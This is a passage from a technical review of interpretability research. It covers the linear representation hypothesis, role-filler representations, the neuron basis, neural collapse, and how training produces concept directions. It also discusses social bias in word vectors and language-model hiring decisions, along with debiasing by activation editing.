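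His point about performance does not settle the matter, because how well a vector steers shows how later layers respond to it, not whether the network ever produces it. We could call a vector natural at a given strength if ordinary inputs move the activations about that far along it. Hewitt's vector might fail this test at some of its four strengths. But the test would also exclude some common steering vectors, since the edits that Grant and colleagues studied, along a single difference of means, pushed activations outside their normal range.

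Hewitt objects to relying on linear structure, not to the claim that networks contain a surprising amount of it. Linear probes and steering often work well, and his experiments don't rule out that some directions behave linearly, as the weak form requires. But if a vector makes a model more truthful at one strength, his results mean we can't assume that doubling the strength will make the model even more truthful, or that the vector will keep its effect when we add a second one. Each combination needs its own test, and he urges safety researchers to put their effort into such evaluations.

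### Roles and fillers

If a sentence's activation were the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same activation, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) argue that networks preserve word order by combining each word with its position. They use a formalism that their coauthor Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990.

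Each word, or filler, has a vector f, and each position, or role, has a vector r. Multiplying every number in f by every number in r gives a table, frᵀ, which represents the word in that role. The tables for all the words add up to one table for the sentence, and a linear step turns it into an activation:

h = W·vec(Σ f_i r_iᵀ) + b

where vec writes the table out as a list. Let "cats" be (1, 0) and "dogs" (0, 1), let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1), and leave out the verb. "Cats chase dogs" then gives a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while "dogs chase cats" gives rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). To find the subject, we multiply the table by (1, 0), which returns the vector for "cats" in one case and for "dogs" in the other. This works for any number of roles if their vectors are linearly independent.

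The formula explains why linear methods succeed so often. Recovering a filler is a linear operation, so a linear probe can do it. Analogies work because changing one filler changes one term of the sum. In Zhang and McCoy's example, replacing 1 with 5 in the second place of a sequence adds W·vec((f5 − f1)r2ᵀ), whatever the other numbers are. In the third place, the same replacement adds a different vector, because the role is different. The change therefore has a consistent direction within a role but not across roles. Sonthalia and colleagues found something similar for kinds of image, although their experiments did not test the role-and-filler account.

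To test the formula, Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. They fitted the formula to the networks' activations, then fed its output to the rest of each network in place of the real activation. On average, the networks still gave the correct answer 99.97% of the time. They also tested the formula on larger language models, using sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". It explained over 60% of the variance in the activation at the final full stop, and over 90% in models designed to represent whole sentences.

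McCoy and colleagues found that the formula closely approximated activations in seven language models, and they used it to edit the activations. After GPT-OSS-20B had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective role to the object's. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

A defender of the linear representation hypothesis could treat "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two separate concepts, each with its own direction. McCoy and colleagues reply that a model would then need a separate concept for every combination of word and position. They also fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still predicted the activations when "scientist" was the subject. This result would be hard to explain if every combination had an unrelated vector. But the researchers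 chose the roles and fillers, and Zhang and McCoy's sentences all followed one template. Ordinary text has no fixed list of roles, and the formula leaves a large part of the variance in the bigger models unexplained.

### A return to single neurons

Other researchers think the field gave up too early on neurons, the network's own units. In a language model, each layer adds its results to a running activation called the residual stream. A neuron's contribution is a·w, where a depends on the input and w is a fixed vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Neurons have directions too, but these are already in the network's weights, so researchers don't need to train a sparse autoencoder to find them.

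Researchers turned away from neurons mainly because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. A famous one in a vision model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic Fellows programme) examines what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

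They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods.

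Other results support this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control one behaviour. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of a 35-billion-parameter model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%.

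In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the classic evidence for superposition. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and estimated that roughly 90% of these units have one main job. He thinks many jobs that seem unrelated developed from a single one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself" during training. The estimate, which he calls preliminary, depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

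The 92.2% figure comes from a single model, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23. With the rise in loss fixed at 2.9%, the share of neurons needed for each token fell with model size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear function, an explanation of one prediction that involves 286,000 neurons would not be simple.

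Even if most neurons each represent one concept, the residual stream may still be in superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this combination because the residual stream has much more need to compress. For example, Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of their output vectors can be mutually perpendicular, so if the neurons represent many more distinct concepts than that, the directions of those concepts must overlap.

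## Why would training produce linear structure?

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, and none of the usual loss functions includes a term for concept directions. Researchers have looked for the source of linear structure in the network's last step, in how gradient descent works, and in the statistics of the training data.

### The last layer and neural collapse

We have seen that an accurate classifier must make its classes linearly separable at the last layer. Even after the network gets every training example right, training can always lower the loss by pushing the classes further apart. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.007 if the correct class's score leads by 5, and about 0.00005 if it leads by 10.

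Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens to the activations in this late phase. They trained 480 image classifiers for 300 or 350 passes through the data, and kept the best one for each of 21 combinations of network design and dataset. The last layer changed in four ways, which together they call neural collapse:

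- The activations of each class shrank towards the class average, until almost no variation within the class remained.
- The class averages became equally far from the overall average and equally far from each other.
- The final step's weight vector for each class lined up with that class's average.
- The network's decision came to match a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest average.

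With C classes, the cosine between any two class averages (measured from the overall average) approaches −1/(C−1). This is the lowest value that all the pairs can share. If C vectors of length 1 all have cosine c with each other, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C−1)c, which can't be negative, so c can't be below −1/(C−1). Two class averages therefore end up opposite each other, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. As the structure emerged, the networks also became more accurate on new images and harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to their inputs.

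Theorists have since tried to show that collapse has to happen. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) cites a proof for wide networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites a proof that, with such penalties, collapse is globally optimal in deep residual networks and deep transformers, the design behind today's language models.

Papyan and colleagues measured only the last layer, on training images, in datasets with equal numbers of images per class. More fundamentally, collapse concerns only the labels the network was trained on. Complete collapse would destroy linear structure for any concept that varies within a class. For example, if every picture of a dog ended up at the same point, no probe on that layer could separate brown dogs from white ones.

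Collapse doesn't produce consistent concept directions either. Suppose a network learns four classes: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. After collapse, the class averages form a regular tetrahedron, and a plane can separate the squares from the circles. But opposite edges of a regular tetrahedron are perpendicular, so the step from red circle to red square is perpendicular to the step from blue circle to blue square, and no single direction leads from circle to square in both colors.

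### The softmax argument

A language model's last step is also linear. It takes the final activation f(x) for a text x and computes its dot product with a vector g(y) for each possible next token y. Softmax then gives the probability of each token:

P(y|x) = e^(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ e^(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. If we compare two tokens, the sum cancels:

log [P(queen|x) / P(king|x)] = f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king))

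A linear probe with the weights g(queen) − g(king) can therefore always read this comparison from the final activation, even in an untrained model. But a gender direction also requires the step from "king" to "queen" to be parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", which the formula doesn't guarantee.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proposes two reasons why the steps might be parallel. In the paper's simplified model of language, each token corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a text determines some of the next token's concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word refers to someone royal, but not whether that person is male or female.

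Linear structure can arise if the model gives the same odds of female against male in every text that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are. By the formula above, g(queen) − g(king) and g(woman) − g(man) then have the same dot product with the activation for every such text, so the two differences have the same projection onto the space spanned by those activations. The condition holds if all the concepts are independent, but it often fails in real language. For example, the odds may differ between a sentence about a nurse and a sentence about a general, even if both leave gender open.

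The other reason concerns gradient descent, and it doesn't need this condition. If a text settles that the next word is female, "king" should have a probability near zero, so training keeps pushing the scores of "queen" and "king" apart. Let Δ be g(queen) − g(king), and let f1 and f0 be the activations for a text that settles gender as female and one that settles it as male. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the loss:

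e^(−Δ·f1) + e^(Δ·f0)

Suppose f1 = (1, 1), f0 = (−1, 1) and Δ = (a, b). The loss is then e^(−a−b) + e^(−a+b). Gradient descent keeps increasing a, because a larger a lowers the loss. It also shrinks b towards zero, because for any a the loss is lowest when b is zero. If the step for "king" and "queen" starts at (0, 3) and the step for "man" and "woman" starts at (0, −2), both eventually point along (1, 0). Their final direction depends on the activations, which they share, not on where they started.

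Jiang and colleagues prove this in general. If the activations stay fixed, the cosine between the steps for any two such pairs of tokens approaches 1. If the activations are trained too, and all the vectors start perpendicular and equally long, f1 − f0 also lines up with that direction.

These theorems cover one small part of next-token prediction, with two texts that each settle a single concept, and they describe the limit of infinite training. Simulations of the fuller model, with three to seven concepts, gave average cosines between 0.971 and 0.997. Jiang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2 7B by comparing its activations for the same sentences in two languages. The average difference between activations for French and Spanish sentences aligned better with the token directions for similar concepts than with those for unrelated ones. The cosines were lower than in the simulations. Jiang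 and colleagues attribute this partly to the complexity of natural language and partly to the possibility that abstract concepts need more than one dimension.

### The causal inner product

Park and others' finding that independent concepts have perpendicular directions depends on how we measure angles, which the softmax formula doesn't determine. If we multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix A and every activation by the inverse of A's transpose, every dot product f(x)·g(y) and every prediction stays the same, but the angles between token vectors can change. For example, the matrix that keeps (1, 0) fixed and moves (1, 1) to (0, 1) turns a 45-degree angle into a right angle.

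Park and others therefore looked for an inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles) that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. They call it the causal inner product. With it, the same vector can serve as a probe for a concept and as a steering vector. As *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language* explains, their method transforms the token vectors like this:

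g′(y) = Cov(g)^(−1/2)·(g(y) − E[g])

Here E[g] is the mean of the token vectors and Cov(g) is their covariance matrix. This transformation, called whitening, gives the vectors the same spread in every direction.

Whitening does not remove the objection that random vectors are also nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis with random token vectors, as in an untrained model, and found the same geometry as in a trained model. Random categories also formed the regular shapes that a follow-up by Park and others had reported for real categories, such as kinds of animal. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, even concepts that depended on each other ended up nearly perpendicular.

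The objection does not apply to parallel directions, because high dimensionality can't explain why the step from "king" to "queen" lines up with the step from "man" to "woman".

### Facts that often occur together

All the concepts in a language model share the same softmax function and training algorithm, so these cannot fully explain why only some concepts have linear structure. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in the training data.

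For each of 24 factual relations, they fitted the kind of linear map described earlier,

o ≈ Ws + b

from the middle-layer activation s for a subject, such as "France", to the final activation o from which the model predicts the object, "Paris". They obtained W from the model itself, by calculating how o responds to small changes in s and averaging the result over eight examples. They then used the map to edit activations. For example, they edited the activation for "Miles Davis" so that the model should say he played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The map's causality score is the share of such edits that work.

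The open language model OLMo comes with tools for reconstructing its training data in the original order. Merullo and colleagues could therefore search about two trillion tokens and count how often each subject and object had appeared in the same training sequence by each of eight points in training. This count had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality score, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone.

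Once a relation's average count of joint occurrences passed a threshold, its causality score was nearly always above 0.9, whether the count passed the threshold early or late in training. The threshold was about 1,000 for OLMo (7 billion parameters), 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion), and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo (1 billion). Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to be sure.

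Given a few examples of the task, the larger OLMo named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but only 44% of the edits worked. A star and its constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average.

Merullo and colleagues also used the relationship in reverse, to estimate word frequencies in training data that they treated as unknown. They fitted a regression to OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. For 65% of objects, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true frequency, compared with 42% when the regression used only the probabilities of the model's answers. The regression was barely better than a simple baseline at estimating how often a subject and object occurred together, which is surprising because that count is the one most closely correlated with linearity. They suggest that these counts are too tightly clustered for the regression to identify outliers.

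All of this evidence is correlational. Common facts differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency, and models also answer questions about common facts more accurately, so the linear map could be a by-product of learning a fact well. To test whether frequency is the cause, researchers would need to train the same model on versions of the data that differ only in how often chosen pairs occur.

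### How concept directions line up during training

Jiang and colleagues' theorem describes the limit of infinite training, where the steps for a concept are perfectly parallel. Real networks seldom reach that limit. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) works out how the alignment of these steps changes during training and where it ends up.

They consider two concepts with two values each, shape and colour. Let u_red be the step from the average activation for red circles to the average for red squares, and let u_blue be the same step for blue shapes. The abstraction score is the cosine between them:

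α = (u_red·u_blue) / (‖u_red‖·‖u_blue‖)

If α is 1, shape has the same direction for both colours, though the steps may differ in length. α is 0 in the tetrahedron that neural collapse produces. It is −0.88 in the earlier example of handwritten digits and raised fingers, where the steps from two to three were (1, 4) and (1, −4).

The score matters in practice because it affects whether a probe will work in a new context. Suppose we take the direction u_red from red shapes and use it to classify blue ones, with the threshold halfway between the two blue averages. Along this direction, the blue averages are α·‖u_blue‖ apart, so each is half that distance from the threshold. If the scores of blue shapes follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ around their class average, then

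error ≈ Φ(−α·‖u_blue‖/(2σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If ‖u_blue‖/(2σ) is 2, the error is about 2% when α is 1, about 25% when α is 1/3, and 50% when α is 0. The formula assumes we already know where to put the threshold for blue shapes.

To see what determines α, we can split the effect of shape into a part S that is the same for both colours and a part R that reverses with colour. Then u_red = S + R and u_blue = S − R. If S and R are perpendicular, the definition of α simplifies to

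α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = ‖R‖²/‖S‖²

So ν measures how strong the reversing part is relative to the constant part. We can calculate it for the raw inputs (νx) and for the target outputs that the network is trained to produce (νy), as well as for the hidden layer. Yang and colleagues prove that in a simple network with one hidden layer, α ends up at

α∞ = (1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy))

Suppose νx is 1 and νy is 0.25. On their own, the inputs have an α of 0 and the targets have an α of 0.6. The network's α falls between them, at (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 1/3, which gives the probe above an error of about 25%.

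The formula comes from the speed at which the network learns each part. Let λ be the strength (squared size) of a part in the hidden layer, and let λx and λy be its strengths in the inputs and targets. Then

dλ/dt = 2γ·λ·λx·λy / (1 + γλ)²

where γ is a constant that depends on the penalty on the output weights. Late in training, γλ is large and the right-hand side is close to 2·λx·λy/(γλ). The solution then grows in proportion to √(λx·λy·t). The ratio between the reversing part and the constant part therefore approaches √(νx·νy), which gives the law.

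Early in training, γλ is small and each part grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to λx·λy. In the example, the constant part's growth rate is four times that of the reversing part. If the initial weights are tiny, the constant part becomes much larger than the reversing part before its growth slows, so α rises close to 1 and only later falls to 1/3. With smaller initial weights, α peaks higher and stays near its peak longer, and training may stop before it starts to fall. A network can therefore have almost perfectly consistent directions that would become less consistent with enough further training.

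The law also shows that α∞ is 1 if the reversing part is missing from either the inputs or the targets. It is missing from the targets if the network has one output for shape and another for colour. For that kind of task, Wang, Johnston and Fusi had already proved that the last layer has perfect abstraction at the lowest possible loss. If the network instead has one output for each of the four combinations, νy is 1, as in the tetrahedron. Whether the network learns a shape direction can therefore depend on how we encode the labels, even when the pictures are the same.

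To get exact solutions, Yang and colleagues had to make strong assumptions. The network has no nonlinear functions, and its loss is the squared error. There are only two concepts, all four combinations are equally common, and the parts of the data due to shape, colour and their interaction are perpendicular. The output weights are always at their best values for the current hidden layer, as if they learned much faster than the other weights. Yang and colleagues therefore also trained small residual networks, which break several of these assumptions, on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres. As the theory predicts, larger initial weights led to a lower peak in α.

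### Depth and nonlinear functions

In a linear network with L hidden layers, the law changes so that the last hidden layer ends with

ν = νx^(1/(L+1)) · νy^(L/(L+1))

provided that all layers contribute equally. Each extra layer brings the result closer to the targets. In the example, α∞ is 0.33 with one hidden layer and 0.50 with four, and it approaches 0.6 as the network gets deeper. Depth increases abstraction only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. If there is one output for each combination of shape and colour, extra depth brings α closer to 0, which agrees with neural collapse. In the residual networks, whose targets had an α of 0.6, the final α rose with the number of blocks, and within the deepest network it increased from earlier blocks to later ones.

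Nonlinear functions tend to reduce α. Yang and colleagues proved that in very wide networks, a ReLU or the error function (a smooth S-shaped curve) multiplies α by a factor between 0 and 1. The small exclusive-or network from the first section shows a similar effect. Before the ReLU, both hidden units depend on x1 + x2, so changing x1 from 0 to 1 moves them by (1, 1) whatever x2 is, and α is 1. After the ReLU, the same change moves them by (1, 0) if x2 is 0 and by (1, 1) if x2 is 1, so α is 0.71.

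In that network, the loss of abstraction makes the task solvable. If α is exactly 1, the four class averages are the corners of a trapezoid. Exclusive-or requires separating the two corners on one diagonal from the two on the other, but the diagonals cross, so no flat surface can do this. A layer that makes the exclusive-or of two concepts linearly separable must therefore have an α below 1 for both concepts.

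The choice of nonlinear function also affects where training ends. Networks that use the error function behave much like linear ones, but ReLU networks depend more on the inputs and less on the targets. If νy is 0, a linear network always reaches an α of 1. Under some further symmetry assumptions, a ReLU network does so only if νx is at most 1. As νx becomes very large, the ReLU network's α approaches −1, so the shape direction for red becomes the opposite of the one for blue.

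Yang and colleagues tested how nonlinear functions affect α in two large models. They replaced GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, with a linear function in one layer and measured α just after that layer. In the vision model DINOv3 ViT-L/16, α for shape increased or stayed the same in each of the 24 layers. In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, they changed only the last layer and tested 18 concepts, each a translation from one language to another with 80 word pairs. Here α was the average cosine between the steps for different pairs, and it increased for all 18 concepts, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average. Probes trained on half the word pairs also became slightly more accurate on the other half, from 94.4% to 95.3% on average, although accuracy for French and Spanish fell from 85.0% to 83.8%.

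These results agree with the theorem, but the effects in Gemma are small, and the edit does not test the theorem exactly. The theorem compares activations immediately before and after a nonlinear function, but in these models the function's output goes through another set of weights and is added to the residual stream before the measurement. The Gemma results also show that a probe can be very accurate when α is only about 0.2. The step between two particular words contains much that is specific to those words, and a probe trained on many pairs can average most of it out.

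### Why the middle layers?

Neural collapse, the softmax argument and the causal inner product all concern the last layer, but many concepts have their clearest linear structure in a language model's middle layers. Lee and colleagues point out that the clearest nonlinear structures in the studies they survey, such as the helix for numbers, were most often in the last layer. We would expect the opposite if the last layer's softmax were the main cause of linear structure.

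Yang and colleagues' theory covers every layer, but it can't explain a peak in the middle either. In their deep linear networks, ν is multiplied by the same factor at each layer, so α can only rise or fall all the way to the last hidden layer. In DINOv3 it rose. Such a peak must come from something the linear theory leaves out, such as the nonlinear functions or the way a language model moves information between words.

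The middle layers may have linear structure because the layer after each of them also starts with a linear step. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) notes that the neurons of the next layer act as linear probes. Training might therefore favour linearly readable concepts at every layer, for the same reason that it favours linearly separable classes at the last one. Henighan and Olah similarly suggested in 2023 that networks may tend to retrieve information in ways that take little computation, though Lee and colleagues consider this largely speculative. But the next layer has only as many probes as neurons, while the 2026 paper proves that the number of linearly readable concepts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Most of those concepts could not have their own neuron in the next layer, so the paper suggests that layers do more than extract individual concepts.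 The argument also doesn't explain why the last layer should have less linear structure than the middle, since a linear step follows both.

The decline towards the output may occur because the last layers specialise in predicting the next token. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes this explanation and cites a study of multilingual models, in which activations for different languages became more similar until about three quarters of the way through the model, then less similar. This suggests that the first and last layers handle the details of each language and the middle layers represent meaning in a more general form. Odonnat and colleagues' experiment with a vision model fits the explanation, because further training on the probed task moved the best results to the last layers.

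Specialisation can explain why a concept becomes harder to read near the output, but not why it was linear in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues make the same point about a 2025 paper by Skean and others, which used information theory and geometry to explain why middle layers often give better representations in general. If joint occurrence in the training data causes linear structure, it may be part of the answer, since Merullo and colleagues' linear maps start from middle layers.

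## What biases can simple structure reveal?

If facts that often occur together in training text can become linear structure, so can the prejudices in that text. In one well-known set of word vectors, the same arithmetic that turns "king" into "queen" turns "computer programmer" into "homemaker". This is social bias, which a network absorbs from its data. In machine learning, "bias" can also mean a tendency to learn some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Networks tend to learn simple solutions, which affects how well they work for different groups of people and which structures researchers find in them.

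### A gender direction in word vectors

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied 300-dimensional vectors trained on Google News. The analogy in the title is weak evidence by itself, because the usual scoring doesn't allow "computer programmer" as the answer. The paper's measurements along a gender direction are more informative.

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" placed occupations along the direction from "he" to "she" in word vectors trained on news articles. The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper and protégé. These positions correlated at 0.51 with American crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is. They also correlated at 0.81 with the positions in GloVe vectors trained on web pages, so the pattern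 was not specific to one newspaper collection or one training method.

A single pair of words is an unreliable guide to the gender direction, partly because words have other meanings (one can "man" a station). Bolukbasi and colleagues took the differences within ten pairs, such as "daughter" and "son" or "Mary" and "John". The differences were not parallel, but one direction, g, accounted for most of their variation, and they used it as the gender direction. All the word vectors have length 1, so w·g is the cosine between a word's vector w and g. Its average absolute value over 327 occupations was 0.08, which they consider substantial. But random vectors in 300 dimensions would average about 0.046, so the agreement with human ratings is better evidence of bias than the size of the cosines.

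To remove the bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues erased g from each word that should be neutral and restored the vector's length. To identify words that should keep their gender, such as "queen" and "mother", they listed 218 words that are gendered by definition and trained a linear classifier to find more, which expanded the list to 6,449 of the three million words and phrases in the full collection. In tests on the original list, the classifier was about 95% accurate when both classes counted equally, so words that are gendered by definition are also close to linearly separable from other words. They then adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally close to both.

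Most crowdworkers judged 19% of the top 150 automatically generated she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the edit, and 6% after it. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician", and scores on standard tests of word vectors barely changed.

### Gender information after the edit

Erasing g makes a neutral word equally close to "he" and "she" but barely changes the distances between neutral words. "Nurse" can still be close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which are also associated with women. Bolukbasi and colleagues knew about this indirect bias and saw some improvement in examples, but did not measure how much remained.

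In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether word vectors still contained gender bias after an edit removed their gender direction. They took the 500 words most associated with women in the original vectors and the 500 most associated with men, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and sorted the edited vectors into two clusters without using labels. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. The clustering method, k-means, assigns each point to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the clusters is flat. A flat surface could therefore still separate the two groups with 92.5% accuracy after the edit.

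They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It recovered the words' original gender association with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% before the edit. Another debiasing method trains new vectors and tries to confine gender to one coordinate. With that coordinate removed, the classifier's accuracy was even higher, at 96.53%.

The *LEACE* theorem helps explain these results. It shows that an edit can stop every linear classifier from separating two groups only if it makes their averages equal. Bolukbasi and colleagues took their gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he". Erasing it doesn't equalise the averages of stereotypically female and stereotypically male words, because those averages also differ in other directions.

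Some of the similarity that remains between words reflects their ordinary meaning. Nurses and caregivers both look after people, so the vectors for "nurse" and "caregiver" should be similar even in a society without stereotypes. Gonen and Goldberg are more concerned about how a later program could use the remaining information. For example, a program trained on past hiring decisions could learn to favour some words associated with men and then favour similar words, without using the direction from "she" to "he".

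### Testing an image classifier for a concept

A probe might find a gender direction in an image classifier that doesn't use it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a test of whether a class score depends on a concept direction. To test whether a classifier associates aprons with women, for example, we would:

1. Collect pictures of women and a set of comparison pictures, and record their activations at one layer.
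2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets, and take the vector v of length 1 that is perpendicular to its surface. This is the concept activation vector.
3. For each picture x of an apron, calculate how quickly the apron score h would change if the activation f(x) moved along v.
4. Count the share of apron pictures for which the score would rise.

The rate of change in the third step is a directional derivative:

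S(x) = ∇h(f(x))·v

The gradient ∇h lists how quickly the apron score changes with each unit. If ∇h is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), their dot product S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step of length ε along v raises the apron score by about 0.4ε. If S is positive for 90 of 100 apron pictures, the final score is 0.9.

Any collection of pictures, even a random one, will produce some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random comparison pictures. They keep a result only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5. In one case this filtered out a misleading result suggesting that dots mattered for recognising zebras.

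"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested how sensitive two widely used ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception v3, were to concepts such as gender and race. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although the training labels did not include gender. The class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to race, most strongly in the layers near the output. This confirmed an earlier observation that the class was associated with one racial group.

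To check the method against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and made the captions more reliable for some networks than for others. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to measure how much it relied on the image. The concept scores closely followed the accuracy on this test. They also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. The participants correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

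The score is a limited measure of bias because it counts how often S is positive, not how large it is, so a score of 1 may reflect a tiny effect. It also describes only the effect of small steps along the vector. The vector itself can reflect other differences between the pictures used to find it. When Kim and colleagues used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, probably because of business suits. Similarly, if the pictures of women were more often taken in kitchens, the apron result could partly be due to kitchens, and the significance test would not detect this.

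### Race and gender directions in hiring

Companies now use language models to screen job applicants. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) gave models real résumés from information technology workers, changing only the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked the models whether to interview each candidate.

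In a simple version of the task, with an instruction not to discriminate, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a request to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared despite the same instructions, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing the language about diversity from the company description made little difference. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés where changing the name changed one model's decision, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender.

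They then edited the activations of four open models. For each layer, they took the difference between the average activations for two groups in a separate, synthetic dataset. They divided it by each unit's standard deviation and scaled it to length 1, which gave a direction u. The edit is

h′ = h − (u·h − b)·u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. Suppose those averages are 8 and 10. The edit moves every activation to 9 along u, whereas plain erasure would move it to 0, where ordinary activations may never be. This difference can matter a great deal: plain erasure left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

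With the edit applied at every layer and token, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. Although the directions came from names, the edit also worked on résumés that had no names and suggested race only through membership of a college's alumni group, such as Howard's or Georgetown's. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. The experiments covered only two racial groups and two genders, and usually left out the detailed job description that a real employer would supply.

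Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with two smaller models. In invented university applications, Gemma 2B admitted 26% more White than Black applicants. Telling the model not to discriminate often widened the gap or made it reject everyone. Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search to find a subspace that represented race, and replaced each applicant's position in it with the average across races. This reduced Gemma's bias by 37–57%.

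The subspace that worked best had 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, far more than a single race direction. It also generalised poorly. The subspace from university admissions helped with hiring, but it could fail if the researchers changed the prompt's format or stated the applicant's race outright. One possible reason is that a search over 500-dimensional subspaces has many more ways to fit the details of its training prompts than a difference of means does. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right.

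A small average gap doesn't guarantee fair decisions. *DSO* (2025) describes a model that hires only men, both as doctors and as nurses. Choosing male doctors fits a stereotype and choosing male nurses goes against one, so a measure that subtracts counter-stereotypical choices from stereotypical ones gives zero. The paper found that existing steering methods often reduced this measure while worsening bias within individual occupations. A model that prefers male doctors and female nurses could show no overall preference for men or women even though gender affects every decision. Editing a single gender direction may not help such a model, because the effect of gender depends on the job.

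Steering can also leave most of a bias in place. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), steering reduced six models' preference for standard American English by 7–21%, measured from the probabilities the models assign to text.

### Where the hiring preferences come from

The direction of the hiring bias, towards Black and female candidates, is unlike that of human employers. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations with invented candidates whose qualifications they could vary exactly. The table gives the difference in positive responses between otherwise equal candidates. The figures for people come from earlier experiments with real employers, and those for models are averages over 20 models trained to follow instructions:

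| Comparison | Human employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Female against male | +4% | +13% |
| Black against White | −32% | +9% |
| Disabled against non-disabled | −41% | −6% |

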